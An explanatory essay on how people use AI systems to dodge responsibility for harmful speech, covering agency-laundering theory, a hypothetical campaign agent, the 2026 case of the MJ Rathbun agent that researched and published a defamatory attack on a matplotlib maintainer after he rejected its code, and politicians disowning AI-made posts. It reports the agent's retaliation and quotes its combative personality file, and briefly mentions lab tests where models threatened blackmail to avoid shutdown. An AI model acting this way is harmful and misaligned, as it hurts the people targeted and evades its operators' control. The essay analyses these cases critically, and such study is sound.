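# Using AI intermediaries to launder responsibility for harmful speech

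## What does it mean to launder responsibility through an AI system?

Responsibility laundering, which philosophers call agency laundering, means having a technology or process do something and letting its involvement obscure one's own responsibility for the result. People can do it with a committee or a scoring formula as well as with software. With AI and speech, this usually means that a chatbot, automated account or AI agent produces harmful words, and the person or organisation behind it treats those words as the machine's own. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by posting or sending messages, without anyone approving each step.

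Such a statement involves several parties. The developer builds the model or system, and the operator sets it up and runs it. A user gives instructions to a system that someone else operates. The target is the person the words harm, and the audience is whoever reads or hears them. These roles can overlap. Someone who runs agent software at home is its operator and also the only person instructing it, and the target of a threatening private message may be its only audience.

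The speech at issue includes defamation (false statements that damage a reputation), harassment, threats, hate speech and deception. In Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues added less obvious wrongs, such as an agent writing to a competitor's chief executive to propose fixing prices, or making claims that manipulate a financial market. They thought such offences were borderline possible at the time. In February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on a software volunteer who had rejected its code, and its operator later said the agent had acted on its own. The bioethicist Adam Schiavi, writing about that case in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, used the phrase "responsibility laundering" for the excuse "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it."

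The excuse "the bot did it" conflates three questions: who caused the words, whose words they count as, and who was at fault. Someone who uses it answers only the first, often truthfully, and lets the listener infer the other two answers.

### The conditions for laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) give the fullest analysis in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They start from what it takes to be morally responsible for an outcome, using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain had a duty to keep the ship safe, his actions are key to explaining the wreck, and he had the capacity to act responsibly, which includes access to the relevant facts. On their view, being responsible means that others may fairly ask him to explain his reasons and intentions.

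A person or organisation launders its agency when all of the following hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some domain.
2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or another entity) has a causal part in what happens there.
3. It credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality, relevance or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
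5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

In one of their cases, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2017 that Facebook's automated advertising system let advertisers target people who had described themselves in their profiles as haters of Jews. There were only about 2,200 of them, too few for an effective campaign, so the system suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had built the categories from users' own answers, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated this use.

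Facebook had authority over its advertising and, the three philosophers argue, a duty not to help racists find an audience. It gave an algorithm a real role in choosing who saw which advertisement. By selling advertising based on those categories without human review, Facebook implied that they were relevant and acceptable. The algorithm's role then drew attention away from Facebook's own choices to build the system, avoid the work of checking it and take the revenue. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not explain those choices.

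Laundering responsibility differs from ordinary delegation because the person who delegates fails to account for her own part in the decision. For example, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject might hand the decision to a committee of people she knows will vote her way, though she could make it alone. When colleagues complain, she tells them that the committee decided. Another chair might also want the subject gone and expect any committee to agree, but delegate because she believes in departmental democracy. The vote may be identical in both cases, and both chairs owe their colleagues an account of what they did. The second can honestly explain why she formed a committee, while the first can use the committee to avoid explaining why she engineered the result.

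This is why Rubel and colleagues count laundering as a wrong in addition to any harm. They stipulate that abolishing the subject may have been permissible, but the scheming chair has still deceived her colleagues and taken away their means of asking for her reasons. Likewise, Facebook could have met all its other duties and still have laundered its agency. With harmful speech, the two wrongs usually occur together. The target suffers the accusation and then finds nobody who will explain why it was made.

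Whether a case counts as laundering depends heavily on the meaning of "adequately". Rubel and colleagues accept that Sandberg's statement was no doubt true, but they call the case laundering because she directed attention to the software when the company owed an explanation of its own decisions. A reader who thinks Facebook owed only a description of the fault and a repair will disagree, and the five conditions don't determine who is right. Rubel and colleagues also leave open whether someone can launder responsibility by accident, though their definition seems to allow it.

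### Lies, malfunctions and responsibility gaps

Laundering responsibility through an AI system requires that the system actually played a part in the harmful speech. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as an AI fake, hoping for what researchers call the liar's dividend, is lying about an AI's involvement, and a listener can refute the lie by showing that the recording is real. Laundering is harder to refute because the AI was in fact involved.

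An honest malfunction is a separate case, and Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, gives a useful test for it. Suppose a coffee chain pays the engineers of a navigation system to make it misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system is working as its makers intended, and Nickel calls its output insincere by design. If a corrupted map had produced the same directions, they would be wrong but not insincere.

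Even a real malfunction does not clear everyone, though. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the case to illustrate the "problem of many hands". Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, so it is hard to blame any single person, but many of the people involved could still have acted differently. A manufacturer gives an account when it reports the fault, what it tested and which warnings it had received, but it may be laundering responsibility if it only points to "a software error".

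Laundering is most often confused with the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004. People normally excuse someone who had no control over an event or could not have foreseen it. Matthias argued that a learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so its maker can neither control nor predict a particular action. In one of his examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, the company loses a lot of money, and the manufacturer can say that it could not have predicted or prevented this.

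Laundering requires a responsible person, and a responsibility gap is the absence of one, so the two cannot both apply to the same thing. But someone can claim there is a gap when there isn't. Matthias also imagined a toy that learns its way around a home and injures a child. Rubel and colleagues add to the example that the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. If the manufacturer then says that machine learning is opaque and nobody could have foreseen the injury, it is using the idea of a gap to launder its agency.

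The plea is persuasive because its premise is often true. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that exact movement or sentence. But someone might still have predicted one of that kind, which is what matters when deciding whether to release the system. Matthias himself allowed that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, although he called this a different point. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and personal injury, says AI developers may likewise call a harm unforeseeable because its specific causal pathway was novel or obscure, and argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility.

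Some philosophers nevertheless think that there are real responsibility gaps. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that in such a gap there may be nobody responsible, rather than someone we have failed to identify. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a post from a Berlin internet research institute, applies the idea to the attack on the software volunteer and warns that targets may be left without an effective remedy. It suggests holding someone accountable for creating or operating a system that can produce such statements, since no human chose the particular statement. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn of the opposite danger, that people looking for a responsible human will blame someone who had no control. Sceptics such as Daniel Tigard and Sebastian Köhler reply that many supposed gaps are simply accidents, for which nobody should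 expect to find a culprit. Rubel and colleagues do not take a side in this debate.

For speech, the disagreement about responsibility gaps is narrower than it looks. Even if nobody is responsible for a particular sentence the system produces, somebody usually decided to connect it to a public account, and the arguments for a responsibility gap are a much weaker excuse for that decision.

### Can a machine assert anything?

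Whose words an AI system produces depends partly on whether a machine can say anything in the full sense. To assert something is to put it forward as true and be answerable if it is false. Nickel separates the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with it, such as asserting, promising or threatening. A route planner can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, well over a hundred steps long, that perhaps no person has ever considered. The content of those directions comes from the system, but Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold the system accountable for them, so the force must be attributed to a person, a company or nobody.

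Nickel uses the term proxy speech for cases where one party speaks on behalf of another, the principal. For example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour without knowing the brand or the price. She chooses the words, but he is responsible for the purchase. Acting through someone else is common. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) mentions a landlord who sells through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. Nickel also saw how a principal could abuse the arrangement. An airline whose ticketing system missed a price rise might claim that the sales do not bind it because they did not reflect its intentions. Nickel expected legal and institutional rules to partly decide such cases.

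Several later writers agree that the machine asserts nothing. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Language models are not, though people can use them to generate proxy assertions. Sparrow and Flenady compare a model's output to the squawk of a parrot trained to react to red things. The squawk may be reliable, but it commits the parrot to nothing, and a model's output becomes testimony only when a human vouches for it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that the random draw a model uses to produce text is neither choice nor authorship. If these writers are right, the machine cannot be an author, so an operator cannot pass authorship to it, though he can still try to claim that nobody said anything.

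Löhr replies to Nickel by imagining a household assistant, "Alexa 2.0", that spends a year learning its owner's habits and then tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't. Amazon can fairly answer that the product is still learning and that no engineer controlled the sentence. But an assertion creates an obligation from one particular speaker to another, and here no human bears it. Löhr concludes that the proxy account fails, and that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that we have no language for what they do. He prefers to extend it. Potts and colleagues were open to something similar in law, where courts might treat a sufficiently distinctive agent rather like a corporation or a dangerous animal. Schiavi objects that legal personhood for agents would formalise an existing way to escape responsibility, producing harms that are nobody's fault.

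In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) raise two other objections to treating chatbot output as proxy speech. First, a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious principal. Second, a proxy is either a mouthpiece, which asserts nothing itself, or a representative with some latitude, which needs the understanding that critics say chatbots lack. They propose that chatbots engage in "proto-assertion", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day.

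These objections are weaker when applied to harmful speech than to chatbots in general. Löhr's examples are small mistakes that an assistant makes in dealing with its own owner, whereas the target of a defamatory post is usually not part of the conversation. He also accepts that a company is responsible if its chatbot produces racist or sexist remarks. And although a general-purpose chatbot may lack a principal, the campaign is an obvious candidate when an agent runs its account.

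Responsibility could be laundered through an AI system even if the system could make assertions of its own. The scheming chair is still responsible for picking her committee, even though its members can speak and vote for themselves. If AI agents were full speakers, an operator who set one on a critic would be in much the same position.

### The consultant and the critic

Suppose a campaign consultant runs an agent that can search the web and post to the campaign's accounts. A local critic publishes an unflattering article. The consultant types "make our critic regret this" and goes home. Overnight the agent publishes a post accusing the critic of taking bribes, which is false. In the morning the consultant tells reporters that the campaign's AI agent reached that conclusion on its own, and he says nothing else. Keep that excuse fixed and vary the instruction:

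| Instruction | What the consultant chose | Is his excuse true? | Is it laundering? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Post exactly this: she takes bribes" | The accusation and its wording | No | Barely; it is close to a plain lie |
| "Accuse her of taking bribes" | The accusation | Only about the wording | Yes |
| "Find something damaging and publish it" | An attack, on whatever grounds | Mostly | Yes |
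| "Make our critic regret this" | A hostile goal | Yes | Yes, while he conceals the instruction |
| "Answer voters' questions about our housing plan" | A harmless task | Yes | Not unless he hides a risk he knew about |

If the consultant gives the agent exact wording, the agent only posts it and contributes nothing to the accusation itself. Anyone who finds the instruction can then show that he lied when he blamed the agent. The vaguer the instruction, the truer and more useful his excuse becomes.

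With the bare goal, all five conditions can hold without any false statement. The consultant is responsible for what the campaign publishes about its critics, and he gave the agent a real part in it. He credits the agent with independence, much as the chair implied that her committee might surprise her. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) criticises this way of talking. It describes "agentic" systems as language models inside software that prompts them repeatedly and gives them memory and tools, and argues that calling them autonomous moves perceived responsibility from institutions to machines. The agent's supposed independence hides the consultant's order, which is what he ought to explain.

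How much responsibility the consultant is laundering depends on what he could have known. The chair knew how her committee would vote, but the consultant may not have known that the agent would accuse anyone of a crime. Rubel and colleagues argue that a party's degree of responsibility depends on what it could reasonably have found out, and that it can launder whatever responsibility it had. If the agent had smeared an opponent the month before, the consultant was nearly as responsible as the chair. If it had only ever written polite rebuttals, he was less responsible, though he still chose the word "regret".

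What he says afterwards also matters. If he had released the instruction, listed the tools he gave the agent and admitted that nobody checked its posts, he would still be badly at fault, but he would not be laundering responsibility.

The housing-plan version is closer to a malfunction. "The agent made it up" is a fair part of the explanation, which becomes adequate once he also says what testing he did and why he let the agent post unsupervised. The explanation becomes laundering if the developer had warned him that the agent invents accusations and he omits the warning.

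Potts and colleagues describe a case with no instruction at all. An AI personal assistant that has adapted to its owner for years picks up her complaints about a coworker, logs on to Twitter for her and posts damaging lies about him. This is about the best candidate for a real responsibility gap, at least for the lies themselves. But the owner had still authorised the assistant to tweet, and a manufacturer had designed it.

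The critic sees the same post in every version. She would need the instruction and the agent's logs to tell the versions apart, and the consultant has both.

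## What happened when an AI agent attacked a software volunteer?

Something close to the invented campaign consultant's story happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the shared code. Late on 10 February (UTC), an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun used the account crabby-rathbun to propose a change on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's volunteers review code.

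### The rejection and the attack

The change was small. It answered an item labelled "Good first issue" that described a minor possible speed-up (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request and called the closure routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts under that title. AI-generated code was taking up so much of the volunteers' time that matplotlib had begun to require a human behind each contribution who could show that they understood the code.

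Shambaugh had also meant this task to teach a newcomer how to contribute. He explained in his second post that describing the problem and measuring the speed-up had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

About five and a half hours after proposing the change, the agent published a blog post of roughly 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice, presented invented details as facts, and speculated that he was insecure and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion.

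Seventeen minutes later, the agent published a second post with lessons for others, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Within another ten minutes it had moved on to a different project's code. It later apologised in the discussion and on its blog, but left the attack online.

### How the story spread

Shambaugh answered publicly on 12 February. He did not keep a count, but his impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog and readers had not seen his account or the full discussion. This suggests that the agent's post persuaded some people.

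The next day the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair that attributed to Shambaugh quotations he had never written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and produced plausible quotations instead. Ars withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) lists the tools involved as ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The reporter, Benj Edwards, covered AI for the site, and Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* quotes him admitting that the irony was "not lost on me". Futurism's *Drawing Lines* later confirmed that Ars had dismissed him.

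Within three days, two AI systems had produced falsehoods about the same man, and in both cases "the AI made it up" accurately described where the words came from. Pixel Envy's headline, *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, treats Edwards's explanation as an excuse. In his third post, Shambaugh credited Edwards with taking responsibility and called the episode an example of accountability working. Readers knew whom to be angry with, and the publication corrected the record because its reputation depended on it, but nobody had yet come forward to answer for MJ Rathbun.

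### The operator's set-up

About a week after the attack, someone published an anonymous post describing how the agent worked. Metodo Viral's *Autonomous Agents and Online Harassment in the AI Era* reports that the post appears genuine, because whoever published it had access to the agent's GitHub account, and that its author did not respond to MIT Technology Review. That access shows that this person controlled the agent, but not that the post is true.

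The agent ran on OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on a person's own computer and acts on its own initiative. According to passages Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post, the operator put the agent on an isolated virtual machine and gave it its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between AI models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

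The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. Its operator told it to schedule reminders for itself to look for projects, check for mentions and respond to comments. The operator also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent did report a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

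OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. The default version already encourages an agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, and it invites the agent to edit the file as it learns who it is. The version that the operator published included these lines, with their original spelling:

- "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!"
- "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you."
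- "Call things out."
- "Always support the USA 1st ammendment and right of free speech."
- "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the agent's configuration was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, and the configuration contained none. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called it very tame and pointed out that nobody had told the agent to be malicious.

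### Testing the operator's defence

The operator said they had thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. This may well be true, but they kept poor track of the experiment and could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had entered the file. The maintainers they were experimenting on had not agreed to take part. The project's purpose also explains only why the agent was submitting code, while the complaints were about its attack on a volunteer.

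The operator's more important claim is that they did not order the attack. Their sentence about this reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly with a "not" missing.

Shambaugh's best evidence on this point is the account's GitHub activity. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Between 07:37 and 15:37 on 11 February, it saved a new blog post every two hours, at 37 minutes past the hour, so software was clearly running the account. But the agent published the attack at 05:21, before that series began, and a person could have messaged it at any time during the night.

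As evidence, the writing style has the same limitation. The attack reads like AI text, and the agent did the research and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have. The operator's own post wanders more, has spelling mistakes, and uses the curly apostrophes of a word processor, while the agent's posts use straight ones. All this makes it very likely that a model wrote the attack. It is much weaker evidence about whether somebody asked for it, because an instruction such as "hit back at him" would not show up in these features.

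The agent's later behaviour is more informative. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was paying close attention. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and could have invented both the account and the file. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off. That would have given an operator a financial motive to stage the affair, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely behind the cryptocurrency.

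The operator's last claim, that they had not read the post before it went up, is the easiest to believe but excuses them the least. They hadn't read it because they had told the agent to handle replies without asking. The claim also covers only the time before publication. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it "you should act more professional" and left it running. They never explained why they let it run for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how their experiment would turn out.

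### Was the attack ordered, likely or unforeseeable?

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator instructing it or approving the post, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person was pretending to be one. Pixel Envy was more sceptical and thought that a person desperate for attention might have constructed the whole thing. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, it was impossible to know from the information then available whether the agent was autonomous. Impersonation was fairly common at the time. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents.

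The 75% covers two scenarios that differ in how responsible the operator is. In one, the operator wrote a combative personality file, and the attack was a predictable result even if they did not intend it. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote its own file and became aggressive without the operator noticing. It may have been influenced by material from Moltbook, where it had spent some time early on. Only the second scenario gives the operator any basis for saying that the attack was unforeseeable.

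The file contains evidence for both stories. The misspelled lines about being a programming god and about the First Amendment sound like a person wrote them, while many others read like AI text. The file also includes an instruction for the agent to inform the user whenever it makes a change. If the agent obeyed, the operator knew about the edits, and if it did not, the operator could still have read the file. Shambaugh thinks the operator supplied several provocative lines, the agent added some, and the operator only loosely monitored the result.

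That seems the most reasonable reading of what is public, although a single short message from the operator would overturn it. Better records could settle most of the matter:

| Evidence | If the operator ordered the attack | If the personality file made it likely | If it was unforeseeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages to the agent on the night of the attack | An instruction to retaliate, or approval of a draft | Nothing about Shambaugh | Nothing about Shambaugh |
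| Dated versions of the personality file | Little help either way | The operator wrote the combative lines, or knew of them | The agent added them shortly before the attack and told nobody |
| Trials of the same set-up with other rejected code | Attacks are rare without an instruction | Attacks are fairly common, and rarer with a milder file | Attacks are very rare with any file |
| The agent's earlier replies to maintainers | Little help either way | Signs of hostility that the operator could have read | Consistently polite |

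The operator held the first two kinds of record. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's history, and the operator supplied one version of the file. According to the later notice that closed the agent's account, the operator would permanently delete the agent's virtual machine, leaving its internal records unrecoverable. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept logs, but each would have only part of the record because the operator rotated among them. Outsiders could still run the trials, using the published file and a range of models.

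### What the operator controlled and could have foreseen

In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent's account defended the operator by arguing that a boss can correct or dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, whereas an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against putting much weight on it. It is also wrong about the facts. The operator chose the agent's task, models and accounts, gave it a public blog, and decided that nobody would check its posts. They could have edited the personality file, told the agent to get approval before writing about a named person, or switched it off, which they eventually did.

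The operator isolated the machine to protect their own data, so they had imagined the agent misusing information. They had also imagined rejection, writing that at worst the maintainers could close a request and block the account. But they seem not to have considered how the agent would respond to being rejected, although they had told it to handle such replies itself and given it somewhere to publish.

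The agent's operator could hardly have predicted that it would pick Shambaugh or write a psychological portrait of him. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like it outside a laboratory. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models in its internal tests tried to avoid shutdown by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs, but it called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A hobbyist who had read about those tests might reasonably have thought they had nothing to do with fixing bugs.

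But angry blog posts about rejections are much more common than blackmail. An agent that imitates human writing is fairly likely to write one eventually if it is told that it is a programming god and shouldn't let anyone intimidate it. The operator could have foreseen that kind of harm with a few minutes' thought, although the file's one real rule, not to be an asshole, gave them some reason to expect better. It is harder to say how likely the harm was, but experiments on what models do with vague instructions are relevant.

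Because of similar cases, anyone who sets up such an agent now can less credibly claim to be surprised if it attacks someone. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. Nobody seems to know how common such behavior is. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) cited the attack on Shambaugh, said he expected both unintended and deliberate harassment by agents to increase, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples.

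This uncertainty doesn't apply to the six days after publication. By then the agent had told the operator that people were objecting, so the operator knew about the problem when they decided to leave the agent running with the attack still online.

### An apology without a name

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology in the operator's post: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The "if" is strange, since Shambaugh had already published three long posts describing what the attack had done.

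Still, the operator gave a fuller account than the consultant in the invented case, who told reporters only that the agent had reached its own conclusion. The operator published the personality file, described the set-up and quoted their own careless replies. If all of it is accurate, the account provides much of the explanation they owed and weakens the charge of laundering responsibility. But nobody can check it. An anonymous author faces no consequences for leaving something out, and this one left out the messages from the night of the attack and any reason for the six days.

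Anonymity also removes the consequences that followed at Ars Technica. Maintainers can't recognise the operator if they encounter them again, and the operator could start another agent under a new name. Shambaugh has nobody to ask for a retraction, and to sue for defamation he would first have to identify the operator. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposed that if agents began writing its articles or completing professional exams, actuaries would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them. An open-source project that accepts work from strangers can't identify or discipline its contributors in the same way. Matplotlib can require a human in the loop, but Shambaugh could not learn from that who was running MJ Rathbun.

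There is a fair case for not publishing the operator's name, because people online were angry and might have made threats out of proportion to what the operator did. Shambaugh had invited the operator to contact him anonymously, and when he later found clues to their location and demographic, he kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. But the operator could have kept their name from the public but given it to Shambaugh in confidence, along with the agent's message logs, and let him confirm publicly that the story checked out. His fourth post still describes the operator as anonymous and unverifiable.

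## How do politicians use AI to disown statements?

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun could stay hidden because the agent's account carried no real name, but politicians rarely can. When an offensive statement appears on a campaign's official account, everyone knows where it came from, so the politician has to argue that the statement wasn't really theirs or that they did nothing wrong.

Politicians can publish AI-made material and, if people object, blame a staff member or call it a joke. They can have an AI persona say things they would not say in person. They can also dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake, hoping for the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get when the public doubts what is real.

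### Blaming a staffer or calling it a joke

Shortly before midnight on 5 February 2026, a 62-second video appeared on Donald Trump's account on Truth Social, his social network. Nearly all of it alleged that someone had tampered with voting machines in the 2020 election. A brief scene at the 60-second mark showed two apes with the smiling faces of Barack and Michelle Obama. *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* (Barrow and Boak, 2026) traced that scene to a separate video that a conservative meme maker had circulated. Mediaite's *Trump Refuses To Apologize for Posting Racist AI Video of the Obamas* describes the posted video as AI-generated.

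The White House gave three explanations for the post in less than a day. On Friday morning the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the scene came from an internet meme showing Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, and told reporters to "stop the fake outrage". By noon the post was gone, and the White House said a staffer had put it up by mistake. That evening Trump told reporters he had seen only the first part of the video. He suggested that he had given it to his staff and that "somebody slipped", according to CBS News' *Trump says he "didn't see" image depicting Obamas as apes*.

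These explanations undermine one another. If the scene was a harmless joke, nobody had made a mistake by posting it. The joke defence was also weak, since *The Lion King* has no apes like these. Michigan Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026) adds that Trump's clip left out the other Democrats whom the original shows as animals. The staffer explanation did not involve Trump, but his own account acknowledged that he had screened some of the video, which KEYT noted was the first such acknowledgement. He also said "we took it down as soon as we found out about it", although it had been online for nearly 12 hours and his press secretary had defended it well before it came down.

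A staffer may well have posted the video, but that does not settle whether the post counts as Trump's statement. He uses the same account to impose import taxes and threaten military action, and the White House did not immediately reply when the Associated Press asked how staff vet posts and how the public can tell when Trump himself is posting. If a tariff announcement on the account counts as his statement, it is hard to see why the last two seconds of a video he had passed on for posting would not.

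Trump's defence was that he hadn't watched a one-minute video to the end. He still had to explain why he hadn't, just as MJ Rathbun's operator had to explain why he hadn't read the attack. Trump said he would not fire the staffer, and when asked whether he would apologise, he said "I didn't make a mistake". He said he condemned the racist part of the video.

Nobody at the White House blamed AI for any of this. AI contributes to such cases by supplying a lot of obviously unreal material. Trump's account and the White House's often repost memes and AI-generated videos, and Barrow and Boak write that his allies typically present them as humour. Since nobody could take the ape scene for real footage, a defender can say that it asserts nothing. That defence only answers a charge of deception, because a racist insult does harm without asserting anything.

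Two months later Trump tried a different defence, accepting that he had posted an AI-generated image and disowning only its meaning. The image showed him in a flowing robe, laying a glowing hand on a sick man. Camino Gonzalez (2026) describes it as Jesus-like in *Trump posts and then deletes Jesus-like AI image of himself*. "It was me. I did post it," Trump said, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says he shared AI Jesus image* (2026), but he said he had thought it showed him as a doctor working with the Red Cross.

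Politicians outside Trump's party have also blamed junior staff. In October 2025, an AI-generated attack ad appeared during a televised debate on the social media accounts of Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor running for mayor of New York as an independent. It showed his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, eating rice with his hands, then invented Mamdani supporters, including a pimp, a drug dealer and a Black shoplifter in a keffiyeh. TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery* quotes Cuomo's spokesman, who called the ad "a draft proposal that was neither finished nor approved". He said a junior staffer had posted it inadvertently, without the usual legal review, and that the campaign had removed it after five minutes.

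This is a fuller explanation than the White House gave, and it may be true, but it only covers the posting. The spokesman did not explain why someone in the campaign had thought the advertisement worth making. OPB's *NYC mayoral candidates make final push ahead of Election Day* (2025) reports that Cuomo soon released another AI-generated advertisement, which showed a fake Mamdani trick-or-treating and carried a disclaimer. According to 404 Media, the deleted advertisement had also carried an AI label, so viewers knew it was made with AI but not who had approved it.

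In the same week as the Obamas video, the Assam branch of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted an AI video in which Himanta Biswa Sarma, who heads the state's government as chief minister, fired at a picture. The picture showed two people wearing skull caps, including the state leader of the opposition Congress party. Scroll reported that the video mixed artificial images with what looked like real footage of Sarma handling rifles. The party called the post unauthorised and suspended Ron Bikash Gaurav, an organiser of its social media team. According to ThePrint's *BJP leadership told Assam unit to kill Himanta shooting video* (2026), Sarma said he had not seen any such video and added, "Whatever I say, I say with full responsibility."

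In another interview, reported by Alt News, Sarma said the video was "fine" except that it should have specified "Bangladeshis". He said the party had deleted it only because the omission made it legally wrong, and that a corrected version would go up, possibly from his own account. He could have watched the video between the two interviews. But a leader who wants to republish a video has adopted its message, whoever posted it first, and calling the original post "unauthorised" then means only that someone breached office procedure.

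The Assam case also shows what AI adds to the old practice of blaming an underling. A party would once have needed the chief minister to take part in a video of him firing at his opponents. With AI, his staff could put him in the scene using old footage, and he could say he knew nothing about it.

Calling AI material a joke can be a legal defense as well as a public one. In September 2026 Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor of New York, defended an AI video of his opponents by saying that people find such things funny and that American politics has always used satire. He seemed to 404 Media to be invoking an exception for satire or parody in the law on such videos. A candidate who relies on that exception admits that the video is his.

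### Speaking through an AI persona

The best-known AI persona of a candidate is AI Yoon, from South Korea's 2022 presidential election. The campaign of Yoon Suk-yeol, who won, recorded many hours of him speaking and used them to build an avatar with his face and voice. The avatar answered voters' questions in short online videos, using saltier humour than the candidate's own to appeal to younger people. When someone asked whether it would save the sitting president or Yoon's main rival if both were drowning, the avatar wished them both luck.

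The campaign advertised AI Yoon as artificial, so nobody was deceived about what it was. Campaign staff wrote its answers, as they told the news agency AFP at the time. The software supplied only a face and a voice, so "the avatar said it" would be no better an excuse for a defamatory answer than the consultant's excuse after the instruction "Post exactly this".

The avatar gave the campaign some distance between Yoon and the tone of the jokes. A remark that might look petty from a future president seems playful from his cartoonish double, and if it falls flat, the candidate never said it himself. This is a mild way to disown a statement, about as old as the political puppet show. It would become more serious if a campaign connected such an avatar to a language model and let it generate its own remarks, because the campaign could then truthfully say that nobody on its staff had chosen a particular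 insult.

A synthetic speaker can also have an honest purpose. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, the authorities arrested journalists along with protesters and opposition figures. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, responded with news videos in which two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama (roughly "the buddy" and "the girl"), read the work of independent Venezuelan outlets. This let the reporters publish without showing their faces. The presenters told viewers in the first programme that they were not real.

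This conceals who wrote a story, but Connectas, unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, published the result under its own name. Someone wronged by a report could complain to an organisation with an address, an editor and a reputation to lose, without learning the name of a reporter who might then be arrested. Individual speakers can therefore stay anonymous without removing responsibility, as long as somebody identifiable is accountable for what they say.

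### Calling a genuine recording AI-made

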